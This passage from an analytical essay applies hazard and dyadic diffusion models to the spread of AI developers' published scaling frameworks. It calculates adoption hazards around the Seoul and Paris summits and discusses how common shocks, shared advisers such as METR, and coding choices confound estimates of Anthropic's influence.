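At any moment, L(t) is the same for every company in the risk set, so the factor exp(γL(t)) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and it cancels. The partial likelihood is therefore the same whether the leader's example multiplied everyone's hazard by ten or had no effect. In the prize draw, giving everyone ten times as many tickets changes nobody's chance of winning. Therneau and colleagues show the same cancellation with age. If age has a linear effect in a Cox model, using patients' current ages instead of their ages at the start makes no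 difference, because everyone has aged by the same amount.

Period dummies lead to the same result in a logit or probit model. In the table of three companies, the column "Elm had already adopted" equals the sum of the dummies for months three, four and five. An analyst could raise the estimate of γ by any amount, lower the coefficients of those three dummies by the same amount, and get the same hazard in every row, so no amount of data could distinguish the two versions. Adding more companies would not help, because their rows would have the same entries in that column.

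A leader's move and a common shock, such as a summit, look identical in the data if both raise every company's hazard equally. Month-specific terms that remove the summit's effect will also remove the effect of the leader's move.

An analyst could avoid the cancellation by measuring time from each company's founding or first model release. At twelve months old, some companies would then have the leader's example to follow and others would not. But this approach assumes that a company's baseline hazard depends only on its age. If companies that reached twelve months in 2025 adopted sooner than those that reached it in 2022, the estimated effect of the leader's example would include the effects of anything else that changed in those three years, including new laws and the Seoul commitments.

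### The first-mover problem

A different problem arises if the leader was also the first adopter, because no other company can then have adopted before its move, whether or not the move had any influence.

Elm could not have followed itself, so this comparison excludes its two rows. Fir and Hazel had no adoptions in the four company-months before Elm's plan was available as an example, and one in the five company-months afterwards. The estimated hazard rises from zero to 20 percent, which makes the hazard ratio infinite. In a logit model with a constant baseline, the likelihood keeps improving as the baseline falls and Elm's effect grows, so no finite estimates maximize it. Statisticians call this *separation*. The usual symptom is an enormous hazard ratio with no standard error, as Stata's *stcox producing missing standard errors* describes for a closely related case.

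Choosing the first adopter as the leader guarantees that there are no adoptions before the leader's move, so an infinite ratio is not strong evidence of influence.

Keeping Elm's rows gives a finite ratio, but an arbitrary one, because it depends on when the analyst starts the clock even though Fir and Hazel behave the same way in every version. The six company-months before Elm's example was available contain one adoption, which is Elm's own. The earlier hazard is therefore one in six and the later hazard is one in five, a ratio of 1.2. Starting the clock a year earlier, when all three companies already existed and none had adopted, adds 36 company-months without an adoption and raises the ratio to 8.4. Starting it in month two, when Elm adopted, gives a ratio of 0.6, which makes Elm appear to have discouraged the others.

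Policy-diffusion studies normally begin observation in the year of the first adoption, a rule Mallinson and Jansa describe as typical. Berry and Berry reasoned that no state is at risk of adopting a policy until one has seriously considered it, and that the year of the first adoption is a practical substitute for that moment, which is hard to date. The rule suits a study of neighbors, because no state had a neighbor with a lottery before New Hampshire adopted one in 1964. But in a study of whether New Hampshire prompted all the others, the rule would remove every year needed for comparison except 1964.

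For scaling frameworks, an analyst could start the clock when METR introduced the concept in 2023. That date is easier to defend than the day Anthropic published its framework, but it leaves only a short comparison period before Anthropic published, when by definition no other company had adopted one.

### What restores an estimate

The leader's effect stops canceling if it differs between companies. The model can include this difference by replacing γL(t) with δE × L(t), where E is a company's *exposure*, or how open it is to the leader's influence. In the simplest case, E is 1 for companies that compete with the leader and 0 for the rest. After the leader moves, a positive δ raises the hazard only for its competitors, so δ affects which company is likely to adopt next.

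Berry and Berry's neighbor count works this way, as the early state lotteries show. New Hampshire adopted a lottery in 1964 and New York in 1967. By 1971, 46 states were still in the risk set, and six of them bordered a lottery state. New Jersey, one of the six, adopted that year. If borders made no difference and the states were otherwise alike, the chance that the next adopter would be one of those six was 13 percent. If having a lottery next door multiplied the hazard by five, the chance was 43 percent. In 1972, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, which both bordered a lottery state, adopted, as did Michigan, which bordered none. The three adoptions by bordering states are evidence for a neighbor effect. A nationwide shock that raised every state's hazard equally would not have favored bordering states, although a slump limited to the Northeast could have.

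Exposure does not fully solve the first-mover problem. If the leader adopted first, L(t) is 1 at every later adoption, so E × L(t) equals E in every draw that the Cox model uses. The coefficient δ then measures any difference between exposed companies and the rest, including differences that existed before the leader adopted. Fir might have published before Hazel because Fir's customers, who are also Elm's customers, were demanding shutdown plans from everyone. Controlling for customer demand would help if the analyst could measure it.

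The lottery study has an advantage over a study of a single leader because many states acted as examples, at different times. Vermont, which adopted a lottery in 1978, had one neighbor with a lottery from 1965, two from 1968 and three from 1973. An analyst can therefore compare Vermont's hazard at different levels of exposure, and also compare Vermont with other states. A study of a single leader has only one change in exposure to analyze, unless companies' exposure to the leader varies over time. Researchers can also design tests around exposure, for example by choosing a measure of rivalry that is unlikely to reflect shared circumstances.

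The other way to restore an estimate is to assume a shape for the baseline. A smooth curve cannot jump at a particular date, so a sudden rise in adoptions after the leader's move can count toward the leader's effect, but the estimate then depends on the curve chosen. Suppose the leader was not the first to adopt, and the other companies' hazard was 1, 2 and 3 percent in the three months up to its move and 4, 5 and 6 percent in the next three. With a flat baseline, the estimate is that the leader's move multiplied the average hazard by 2.5, from 2 to 5 percent. With a baseline that rises by one percentage point each month, the estimate is that the move had no effect. Only outside knowledge could justify choosing one baseline over the other. Even if the hazard did jump, the cause would be unclear if a scandal or a new law came in the same month.

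If the leader was the first to adopt, a smooth baseline does not help a simple before-and-after comparison. Whatever the baseline's shape, the model can fit the earlier months without adoptions perfectly by making the whole baseline tiny and the leader's effect enormous. The analyst would need another source for the earlier hazard, such as the rate at which the same companies adopted previous safety practices. The accuracy of the estimate would then depend on how closely that source matches the hazard before the leader's move.

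### Pairs of companies

The models so far are used to estimate when a company adopts a practice, while a *dyadic* model is used to estimate whom it copies. In the data for a dyadic model, each pair of organizations has two rows per period, so that each member appears once as the possible receiver of a policy and once as the possible sender. Researchers had long used such data to study which countries fight each other. Craig Volden brought the approach to policy diffusion in *States as Policy Laboratories* (2006), a study of how states changed their health insurance programs for children.

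The advantage is that a row can hold facts about the receiver, the sender and the relationship between them. For AI developers, these might be the receiver's size, whether the sender's policy had worked well, and whether the two companies compete or have shared staff. An analyst could then test whether companies are more likely to adopt their closest rivals' policies than those of distant companies.

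The outcome is harder to define, because researchers can observe a war between two countries but not one state's influence on another. They therefore usually record a 1 when the receiver adopts a policy that the sender already had. Gilardi stresses in *Who Learns from What in Policy Diffusion Processes?* (2010) that a 1 indicates only potential imitation, since the receiver may never have heard of the sender's policy.

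Boehmke's *Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?* (2009) showed mathematically and with simulations that the usual form of this model can greatly overstate emulation. Because some organizations adopt early, later adopters appear to copy them even when every organization acts independently.

An invented example shows how the error arises. Ten companies, four large and six small, are possible senders, and three of the large ones and one small one have adopted a practice. An eleventh company pays no attention to any of them and has a 10 percent chance of adopting this month. If it adopts, the analyst will record it as imitating the four earlier adopters but not the other six, which have nothing to copy. The average chance of a recorded imitation is therefore 7.5 percent for pairs with a large sender and 1.7 percent for pairs with a small one. The analyst would conclude that companies are over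 four times as likely to copy large companies as small ones, when the difference arises only because a larger share of the large companies had already adopted. In a study of scaling frameworks, any trait that Anthropic shared with other early adopters could seem to attract followers in this way.

Boehmke's correction keeps only the rows in which the receiver could have emulated the sender. In the invented case, this leaves the four senders that had adopted, and the chance is 10 percent whatever their size. Gilardi applied the correction to cuts in unemployment benefits in 18 wealthy countries, which reduced the data from 6,409 observations to 3,332. His main findings held either way, although most coefficients were smaller without the correction. According to Gilardi and Füglister, the danger is greatest when organizations either have the policy or lack it and most are moving toward having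 it. The spread of scaling frameworks fits that description if the analyst records only whether each company has one.

Even after the correction, the data count the same adoption more than once. If the twelve companies on METR's list had all published on different dates, the second would have one earlier adopter to imitate, the third two, and the twelfth eleven. The data would contain 66 imitations but only eleven adoptions after the first. Treating the 66 as independent would make the results look much more certain than they are. Gilardi and Füglister suggest at least adjusting the standard errors to account for the relation between rows with the same receiver. Gilardi's own model also accounts for rows that share a sender or a year.

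An analyst also couldn't tell from those 66 imitations whom any company copied, because when the twelfth company publishes, its pairs with all eleven earlier adopters get the same score. The method is more informative when policies have several parts that can differ. The health insurance programs Volden studied had six components, so a state could move closer to one state and further from another. An analyst could treat METR's nine elements similarly and record whether each new or revised framework moved closer to Anthropic's, OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's. Two companies might still arrive at the same element independently, or take it from METR.

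A newer method estimates who influences whom from the adoption dates. *A Diffusion Network Event History Estimator*, by Harden, Desmarais and colleagues, adds such an inferred network to the ordinary discrete-time model. Researchers can look for a lasting tie between two states by checking whether one repeatedly adopts after the other across hundreds of policies. AI developers have so far adopted only a handful of safety practices with usable dates, which gives the method far less data.

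## The published scaling frameworks worked through as an example

Nobody seems to have published a hazard model of AI developers' safety practices. Research on scaling frameworks mostly compares their contents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for example, describes how they differ in risk thresholds, testing frequency and promised safeguards. But with only twelve frameworks, an analyst can calculate hazards by hand.

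The table gives the date of each company's first published version, counting drafts, along with three government summits on AI.

| Date | Company or summit | Document or event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park summit, Britain | First summit in the series |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (Beta) |
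| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul summit, South Korea | Sixteen companies promise frameworks |
| 17 June 2024 | Naver | AI Safety Framework |
| By 6 July 2024 | Magic | AGI Readiness Policy |
| 3 February 2025 | Meta | Frontier AI Framework |
| 6 February 2025 | G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework |
| 10 February 2025 | xAI | Risk Management Framework (draft) |
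| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris summit, France | Deadline for the Seoul promise |
| 11 February 2025 | Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework |
| February 2025 | Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework |
| By March 2025 | Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework |
| By March 2025 | Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment |

Some of these dates are firmer than others. Magic, a startup that builds AI for programming, had published its policy by 6 July 2024, when Clark (2024), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote about it in his newsletter, *Import AI 378*. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) is dated only by month. Amazon and Nvidia had published their frameworks by March 2025, when METR (2025) included both in a comparison. The earliest possible dates are harder to set. METR's August 2024 comparison covered only three frameworks, mentioned Magic's in a footnote, and left out Naver's,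 which had been public for ten weeks, so a framework's absence from that comparison is weak evidence that it did not exist.

METR lists the twelve policies in what looks like rough order of publication, with Amazon just before xAI and Nvidia last. This order suggests that Amazon published in February and Nvidia in February or early March. The main calculation below uses February for both.

Naver (2024) gives 17 June as the framework's initial publication date, but an English version on another Naver site is dated 7 August. Which date an analyst uses hardly affects the hazard, because both fall in the long gap between the Seoul and Paris summits.

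### What the companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the companies' promise on 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025, if they had not already done so. The promise was voluntary, and the announcement set no penalty for breaking it.

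In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company undertook to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless safeguards reduced it. Each would also explain how it planned to keep its models below those thresholds and what it would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. The text also covers internal responsibility for the commitments, public reporting and the role of outsiders in assessing risks.

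A company could base its thresholds on estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people would use the model, instead of the model's capabilities. A framework could therefore satisfy the promise without the capability thresholds that METR looks for.

Ten of the sixteen companies had published a framework by March 2025, if xAI's draft counts. IBM and Samsung have documents that METR does not count, and the other four companies had published no framework. The British press release had named two of those four, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, in its opening paragraphs as examples of signatories.

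Magic, Nvidia, 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. The UK government added organizations to its public list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. Magic had published its policy at least seven months before that update, so signing probably didn't prompt the policy, although the publicity around Seoul might have. Nvidia may have signed and published its framework within weeks of each other. If so, deciding to publish could have led Nvidia to sign as easily as signing could have led it to publish.

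### The hazard in four periods

The twenty eventual signatories can serve as a first risk set. Anthropic leaves it by publishing its framework on 19 September 2023, so nineteen companies remain. As with the four invented companies, each company counts as at risk for the whole period in which it publishes, which here is a month.

Eight months passed between Anthropic's publication and the Seoul summit. Seventeen companies published nothing in that time, so they contribute 17 × 8 = 136 company-months. OpenAI published in the third month and Google DeepMind in the eighth, which adds 3 + 8 = 11. Two adoptions in 147 company-months give a hazard of 0.014 per month. The same method gives the other rows.

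| Period | Who adopted | Company-months at risk | Hazard per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's publication to Seoul | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | (17 × 8) + 3 + 8 = 147 | 2/147 = 0.014 |
| Seoul to the end of January 2025 | Naver, Magic | (15 × 8.4) + 1 + 2 = 129 | 2/129 = 0.016 |
| February 2025 | Meta, G42, xAI, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia | 15 × 1 = 15 | 7/15 = 0.47 |
| March to December 2025 | None | 8 × 10 = 80 | 0/80 = 0 |

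The last row relies on METR, whose March and December 2025 comparisons cover the same twelve companies. The counts also agree with the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a November update that found that at least twelve companies had published or announced frameworks, over half of them in 2025.

The hazard barely changed after Seoul, rose about thirtyfold in February 2025, and then fell to zero. If Amazon and Nvidia published in March instead, the hazard was 5/15, or 0.33, in February and 2/10, or 0.20, in March. The burst would then have lasted two months, but it would still have been next to the Paris summit.

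Chance cannot plausibly explain the February burst. From Anthropic's publication to the end of January 2025, there were four adoptions in 276 company-months. If the fifteen remaining companies had kept that hazard and acted independently, the chance of seven or more publishing in February would have been less than one in a billion. Either something raised many companies' hazards at once, or the companies influenced one another.

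A single model column for "after Seoul" would give a misleading answer. Nine companies adopted in 224 company-months between the summit and the end of 2025, a hazard of 0.040. That is about three times the hazard before Seoul, but the hazard was not close to 0.040 in any of the three later periods. A column for the weeks around the deadline would fit the record much better, because the promise seems to have affected the hazard mainly when it fell due.

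### The burst and the Paris deadline

The burst began more than sixteen months after Anthropic published its framework. Anthropic could still have influenced it, since a company may need months to write a framework and get its executives to approve it. But the seven companies included a chipmaker, an Abu Dhabi technology group and the owner of Facebook. They would be unlikely to finish in the same month if each had been responding to Anthropic at its own pace, whereas the deadline gave them a reason to do so.

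Several of the companies also connected their frameworks to earlier promises. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) presents the framework as "in line with the commitment" the company made in Seoul. G42 (2025) noted in its announcement that it had signed the commitments, and Cohere (2025) described its framework as part of several industry commitments. These statements fit the dates but are not conclusive, because companies may prefer to explain a decision by citing a public promise rather than a competitor's example.

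The companies had little time to copy one another within the burst. Meta (2025) published on 3 February, G42 on 6 February, xAI on 10 February and Cohere on 11 February. A company might have hurried its announcement because it saw another's, but it could hardly have written a framework from scratch in response.

Companies that had already adopted a framework also made safety announcements in the same weeks. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) announced a revision on 4 February, which Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) connected to the summit the following week. On 7 February, OpenAI (2025) issued an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris summit. Neither counts as an adoption, but they suggest that the summit affected the timing of safety announcements generally, not just of first frameworks.

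The two adoptions between Anthropic's publication and Seoul also came close to summits. On 26 October 2023, a few days before the Bletchley Park meeting, OpenAI (2023) described a Preparedness Framework that it was developing. Only 37 days had passed since Anthropic published its policy, and OpenAI might have started in response or might already have been working on its own framework. The framework appeared in December, and OpenAI later wrote that it had published it "following the Bletchley summit".

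Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit. *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many members follow AI safety, expressed the hope that the company had rushed to release something in time for it. This was a guess, and the post called the document disappointing unless stronger commitments followed soon. The announcement itself gives some support to the idea that governments played a part. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote that the framework followed "the emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling". That was the British government's name for such policies, while Anthropic called its own a Responsible Scaling Policy.

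Even the hazard of 0.014 is therefore hard to attribute to Anthropic's example. Anthropic was the first to adopt, so there is also no earlier hazard to compare it with. Without Anthropic, the figure might have been lower or the same.

### Whether Anthropic influenced the promise

Anthropic may have contributed indirectly to the burst of adoptions in February 2025. If its framework helped persuade governments to ask for such documents, or shaped what they asked for, some of those adoptions were delayed effects of the framework's publication.

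There is some evidence for this. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic wrote that it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies, and that this motivated it to publish its own. Anthropic (2023) also hoped that the policy would usefully inspire policymakers. By the time of the Seoul summit, governments had three published frameworks to draw on, and the press release said that some companies had already done what the promise required. Anna Makanju of OpenAI said in the UK government release that the commitments would promote practices "like the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year".

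The contents are similar too. The Seoul provision not to develop or deploy a model in the extreme case resembles the pause commitment in Anthropic's original policy.

But the governments could have taken these ideas from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or METR. METR's proposal had also inspired Anthropic, and its founder, Beth Barnes, welcomed the Seoul promise and described it as an agreement to set "red lines". If METR's proposal would have reached officials without Anthropic's policy, Anthropic deserves less credit for the summit. Early drafts of the Seoul text, or interviews with the officials who wrote it, would be better evidence on this point than adoption dates.

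Controlling for the summit would remove the effect of the deadline, along with any influence Anthropic had through the summit. Leaving the summit out would attribute to Anthropic everything that governments did on their own. An analyst therefore has to decide whether to estimate Anthropic's direct influence on other companies or its total influence, including through governments.

### A stricter coding rule and an earlier risk set

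Drawing the risk set from a group that existed before Anthropic published its framework avoids the bias of selecting companies by a promise they made later. DailyAI's *Tech companies across the globe commit to fresh set of voluntary rules* (2024) names seven companies that made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Removing Anthropic leaves six companies in the risk set.

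The middle column below keeps the twenty signatories but changes the coding rule, so that a framework counts as adoption only if it has capability thresholds under METR's classification. Naver, Cohere and Nvidia then count as non-adopters and stay in the risk set until the end of 2025.

| Period | Any framework, 20 signatories | Capability thresholds, 20 signatories | Any framework, 7 White House companies |
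|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's publication to Seoul | 2/147 = 0.014 | 2/147 = 0.014 | 2/43 = 0.047 |
| Seoul to the end of January 2025 | 2/129 = 0.016 | 1/136 = 0.007 | 0/34 = 0 |
| February 2025 | 7/15 = 0.47 | 5/16 = 0.31 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| March to December 2025 | 0/80 = 0 | 0/110 = 0 | 0/10 = 0 |

The February burst appears in every version. Under the stricter rule, only Magic adopted between the Seoul summit and the end of January, so the hazard was half what it had been before the summit. With so few adoptions, that drop means little, but it does not support the idea that signing had an immediate effect.

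In the months after Anthropic's publication, the White House companies had a hazard of 4.7 percent a month, more than three times the figure for the twenty signatories. Two of the six adopted before Seoul, compared with none of the thirteen other companies that eventually signed the Seoul promise. This is consistent with Anthropic's example mattering most to its closest rivals, several of which are in this group. But governments had also paid more attention to these companies, which had already made promises to the White House. At least two of them prepared statements for the Bletchley Park summit.

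One of those statements shows how much a single coding decision can matter in a group of six. On the same day as OpenAI's update, Microsoft (2023) described its arrangements for governing AI, including red-teaming and a joint board with OpenAI that reviewed the most advanced models before release. If an analyst counted this as a framework, Microsoft's adoption date would move from February 2025 to October 2023, and the White House companies' hazard between Anthropic's publication and Seoul would rise from 0.047 to 3/37, or 0.081.

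Excluding xAI's draft would only reduce the February burst from seven companies to six. But OpenAI labeled its first framework a beta, and Naver later did the same. If betas are also excluded, Google DeepMind is the only company that followed Anthropic before Seoul. Google DeepMind described its framework as exploratory and aimed to implement it fully by early 2025, so requiring full implementation might leave no followers before Seoul.

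### Revisions and legal duties in 2026

Several of the twelve companies revised their frameworks in 2026, including Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft, whose *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is dated February. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is undated but is probably also from 2026, because METR's December 2025 comparison still used the document's earlier title. Meta's original covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and the new version adds loss of control over AI. These revisions do not change any company's adoption date.

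Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), published on 7 July, is harder to classify. The 2024 version included a scale for assessing whether people might lose control of advanced AI systems. The 2026 version omits that scale and focuses on the services Naver builds with AI. It aims to prevent physical harm, economic loss and unjust discrimination. Naver still has a published framework, but an analyst who required a policy on catastrophic risks might record a lapse.

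Since January 2026, California has required large developers of frontier models to publish a framework, so the record should mark which documents a company had to publish. Anthropic's, Meta's and xAI's revisions were probably required. Whether Microsoft's was required depends on whether the company meets the law's definition of a large developer. Naver cites South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, as part of the changing environment that led to its new version, but does not say that the act required it to publish one.

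The mark will matter most for first frameworks. At the end of 2025, eight of the twenty signatories had not published a framework that met METR's definition. If a law obliges one of them to publish, the publication date will reflect when the duty began, and will be weak evidence of other companies' influence. To study voluntary adoption, an analyst can treat such a company as censored from the day the duty begins.

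## How adoptions cluster without influence

If a law requires several companies to publish a framework in the same month, the shared date is not evidence that they copied one another. Other causes can cluster adoptions just as well but are harder to notice. *Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) quotes an example from the sociologist Max Weber, in which many people in a street open their umbrellas at once when a shower begins, each in response to the rain.

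People who open their umbrellas at the same time may be responding to the same rain, which is a common shock. They may also have heard the same forecast, which means they had a shared adviser. Or they may simply be alike, as when cautious friends all carry umbrellas and open them at the first dark cloud. All three conditions apply to AI developers, who read the same headlines, consult some of the same safety researchers, and in several cases have similar origins and worries. To rule out these explanations, an analyst needs to know when a shock occurred and which companies it reached, which companies an adviser spoke to and when, and what the companies were like before any of them adopted the practice.

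### A drug that doctors seemed to copy

In the 1950s, the sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel studied how 125 doctors in four small Illinois cities began to prescribe tetracycline, a new antibiotic. They dated each doctor's first use from prescription records and asked the doctors whom they turned to for advice and discussion. The study, published as *Medical Innovation* (1966), became a standard example of a new practice spreading through personal contact.

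Van den Bulte and Lilien suspected that the drug makers' marketing had more influence. Lederle, which launched the first version in November 1953, budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in the first year, about two a week. Its sales representatives also visited doctors. When interviewers asked doctors what had first influenced them to use the drug, 57 percent credited sales representatives and 7 percent credited colleagues. Colleagues mattered more later, and 20 percent of doctors said colleagues had influenced them most.

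To test the suspicion, Van den Bulte and Lilien fitted a logit hazard model to 121 of the doctors over 17 months, and 105 of them had adopted by the end. The main covariate was the share of a doctor's relevant colleagues who had already adopted. Relevant colleagues were defined either as those the doctor talked to or as those with similar contacts, whom the doctor might imitate for fear of losing status. The researchers used two measures for each definition, their own and one built by the sociologist Ronald Burt. They then added the volume of advertising in three medical journals, assuming its effect faded by a quarter each month.

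| Colleagues who had adopted | Coefficient without advertising | Coefficient with advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contacts, own measure | 0.64 | −0.16 |
| Direct contacts, Burt's measure | 1.18 | 0.53 |
| Similar contacts, own measure | 0.98 | −0.44 |
| Similar contacts, Burt's measure | 0.81 | 0.03 |

When the model leaves out advertising, all four coefficients are statistically significant, though the smallest only at the 10 percent level. They imply that a doctor's odds of adopting were two to three times as high when all relevant colleagues had adopted as when none had. When the model includes advertising, none of the coefficients is significant. Lederle's advertising and the number of adopters had grown together over the months, so without advertising in the model, the estimated effect of colleagues included the effect of advertising.

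The result has a weakness that matters for AI developers. The advertising measure changes from month to month but is the same for every doctor, so anything else that grew at a similar pace might have affected the coefficients in the same way. Van den Bulte and Lilien point out that an earlier analysis with a Cox model, which removes whatever all doctors share in a month, had also found only weak effects of colleagues. The data therefore show that, within a given month, doctors were not detectably more likely to adopt if more of their colleagues had adopted. The case that advertising caused the overall rise depends largely on the history of Lederle's campaign and on what doctors told interviewers. Van den Bulte and Lilien also concede that a strong marketing effect could hide a moderate effect of colleagues.

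Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente (2011), in *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion*, still found contagion in the adoption of a later product after controlling for marketing. Its strength depended partly on how heavily the earlier adopters used the product. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption*, a study of doctors in Manhattan, also found effects of both marketing and contagion.

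An analyst can control for a shock only after identifying it and recording when it happened and whom it reached. Adding a separate term for each month is a poor substitute, because these terms can remove a leader's effect along with the shock's. If a shock hit the leader's closest rivals harder than other companies, the monthly terms would not fully remove its effect, and the analyst would mistake the remainder for influence. This is a real risk with AI developers, because governments and journalists pay most attention to the few largest, which are also one another's closest rivals.

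### A calendar of shocks for AI developers

Analysts should include the Seoul promise and its Paris deadline among the shocks they measure. The table lists other shocks and the practices each could have affected.

| Date | Event | Practices it could have moved |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | All three, over a long period |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make commitments at the White House | Red-teaming, system cards |
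| Autumn 2023 | Britain asks companies for their safety policies before the Bletchley summit | Scaling frameworks, red-teaming |
| 15 September 2026 | OpenAI confirms joint work on a standards body | Testing before release, incident reports, outside audits |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign a White House accord | Safety teams, outside evaluations, internal controls, board committees |
| Early December 2026 | Companies sign the Dumfries House Principles | No single practice |

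ChatGPT's release is the hardest of these to model. It drew new companies into the market, which enlarged the risk set, and it led existing companies to release more models, which gave them more occasions to publish system cards. It also made AI risk a subject for governments. These effects built up over years, so an indicator variable that changes from 0 to 1 in December 2022 would capture them poorly, and they would be hard to distinguish from a slow rise in the baseline hazard.

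In July 2023, Google, OpenAI and other companies promised the White House that they would have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, and would report publicly on what the models could and could not do. Google introduced its AI red team to the public that same month, and OpenAI announced its network of outside testers in September. Both companies had made the same promise, but someone who saw only the dates of these two announcements might think that OpenAI was following Google.

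Britain's request to companies before the Bletchley summit covered "responsible capability scaling" among other subjects, so it is a plausible cause of early work on frameworks. Companies published their answers in late October 2023, but they must have known about the request before then, and Britain had announced in June that it would host a summit. The shock dates from when companies began to expect the scrutiny. If that was June, Anthropic's framework of 19 September also came after the shock, and the apparent leader may have been responding to the same pressure as its followers.

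Three of the events of 2026 fell within two weeks. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create an AI standards body (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). The body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*), and the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027. On 22 September, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of the most advanced AI. A week later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord at the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

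These events probably shared a cause. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* attributes the mood behind the accord partly to a run of cybersecurity incidents, above all a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An incident, a standards plan, a diplomatic statement and an accord came so close together that no model could estimate their separate effects. An analyst would do better to treat them as one shock with several parts.

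The accord should still affect adoption dates, because it now has deadlines. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the White House's AI task force and the developers agreed in early December 2026 on dates for four of the accord's commitments. Companies are to have safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December, and internal controls and independent compliance committees by 31 January 2027. They will probably announce these close to the deadlines, as they did with frameworks before Paris. If Google sets up a compliance committee in mid-January and Meta does so a week later, the order will be almost no evidence that Meta followed Google.

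The Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting that King Charles hosted in Scotland, will be harder to connect to specific safety practices. Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to make AI "safe, honest and transparent by design". A company could cite that phrase to explain almost any safety practice it adopted afterwards. The negotiations also lasted two months, so the signing date is a poor guide to when the principles began to affect the companies' plans.

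### METR as a shared source

A shared adviser can produce a sequence of adoptions that looks like one company leading others. Suppose a safety researcher suggests publishing failure reports to Alder, Birch and Cedar on the same day. Alder's managers take three months to approve the idea, Birch's take seven and Cedar's take nine. Birch and Cedar appear to follow Alder, four and six months later. But they would have published on the same dates even if Alder had never existed, though perhaps none of the three would have published without the researcher's suggestion.

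METR could be that researcher for scaling frameworks, since it says it introduced the concept in 2023 and Anthropic has credited it.

In principle, adoption dates could show whether Anthropic or METR led. If METR led, a company's hazard of adoption should have risen once METR brought it the idea, whether or not Anthropic had published anything. If Anthropic led, the hazard should have risen after Anthropic published on 19 September 2023. Testing this would require a record of when METR approached each company and a long enough interval between that approach and Anthropic's publication. METR gives only the year, and the interval can have been no longer than nine months. Anthropic is the only company known to have adopted during that interval, which is consistent with METR's influence but is a single case.

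The order of adoption could also differ, since METR's closest contacts should have moved first under one account and Anthropic's closest rivals under the other. But these groups overlapped. OpenAI competed directly with Anthropic, and the team that became METR had tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. A company that METR advised early but that did not compete with Anthropic would be more informative, as would a close rival of Anthropic that had no dealings with METR.

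The frameworks' vocabulary provides a little more evidence. According to METR's comparison, Anthropic uses the term "Capability Thresholds", Google DeepMind "Critical Capability Levels" and Amazon "Critical Capability Thresholds". Amazon's term is at least as close to Google DeepMind's as to Anthropic's, so later adopters may have drawn on several earlier frameworks. But these are ordinary words, and the versions METR compared include later revisions. Drafts and correspondence would be much stronger evidence of influence.

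Both accounts may also be true. METR's idea might have failed to spread without a company willing to try it, and Anthropic's example might then have helped METR persuade the others. In that case, the other companies would have adopted later if either METR's idea or Anthropic's example had been missing.

### Governments that learn only from themselves

Organizations can also adopt a practice at similar times without a shock or an adviser, because they face the same problem and independently reach the same answer. In *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008) asked how much of the usual evidence for diffusion would appear if governments behaved this way. In their model, each government knows where a policy stands ideologically but not how well it will work. It chooses twice and may learn about the policy's benefits in between. In one version, governments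 learn only from their own experience, while in the other they can also learn from one another's experiments.

A simplified example with companies shows how the two versions differ. Publishing failure reports costs a company an amount c each year, which varies between companies. The yearly benefit is either 4 or 0, with equal chances. It is the same for every company, but nobody knows which it is until someone has published for a year. A company that tries the reports for one year, and continues only if they prove useful, can expect to gain

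(2 − c) + ½(4 − c) = 4 − 1.5c

over two years. Trying is therefore worthwhile if c is below about 2.7.

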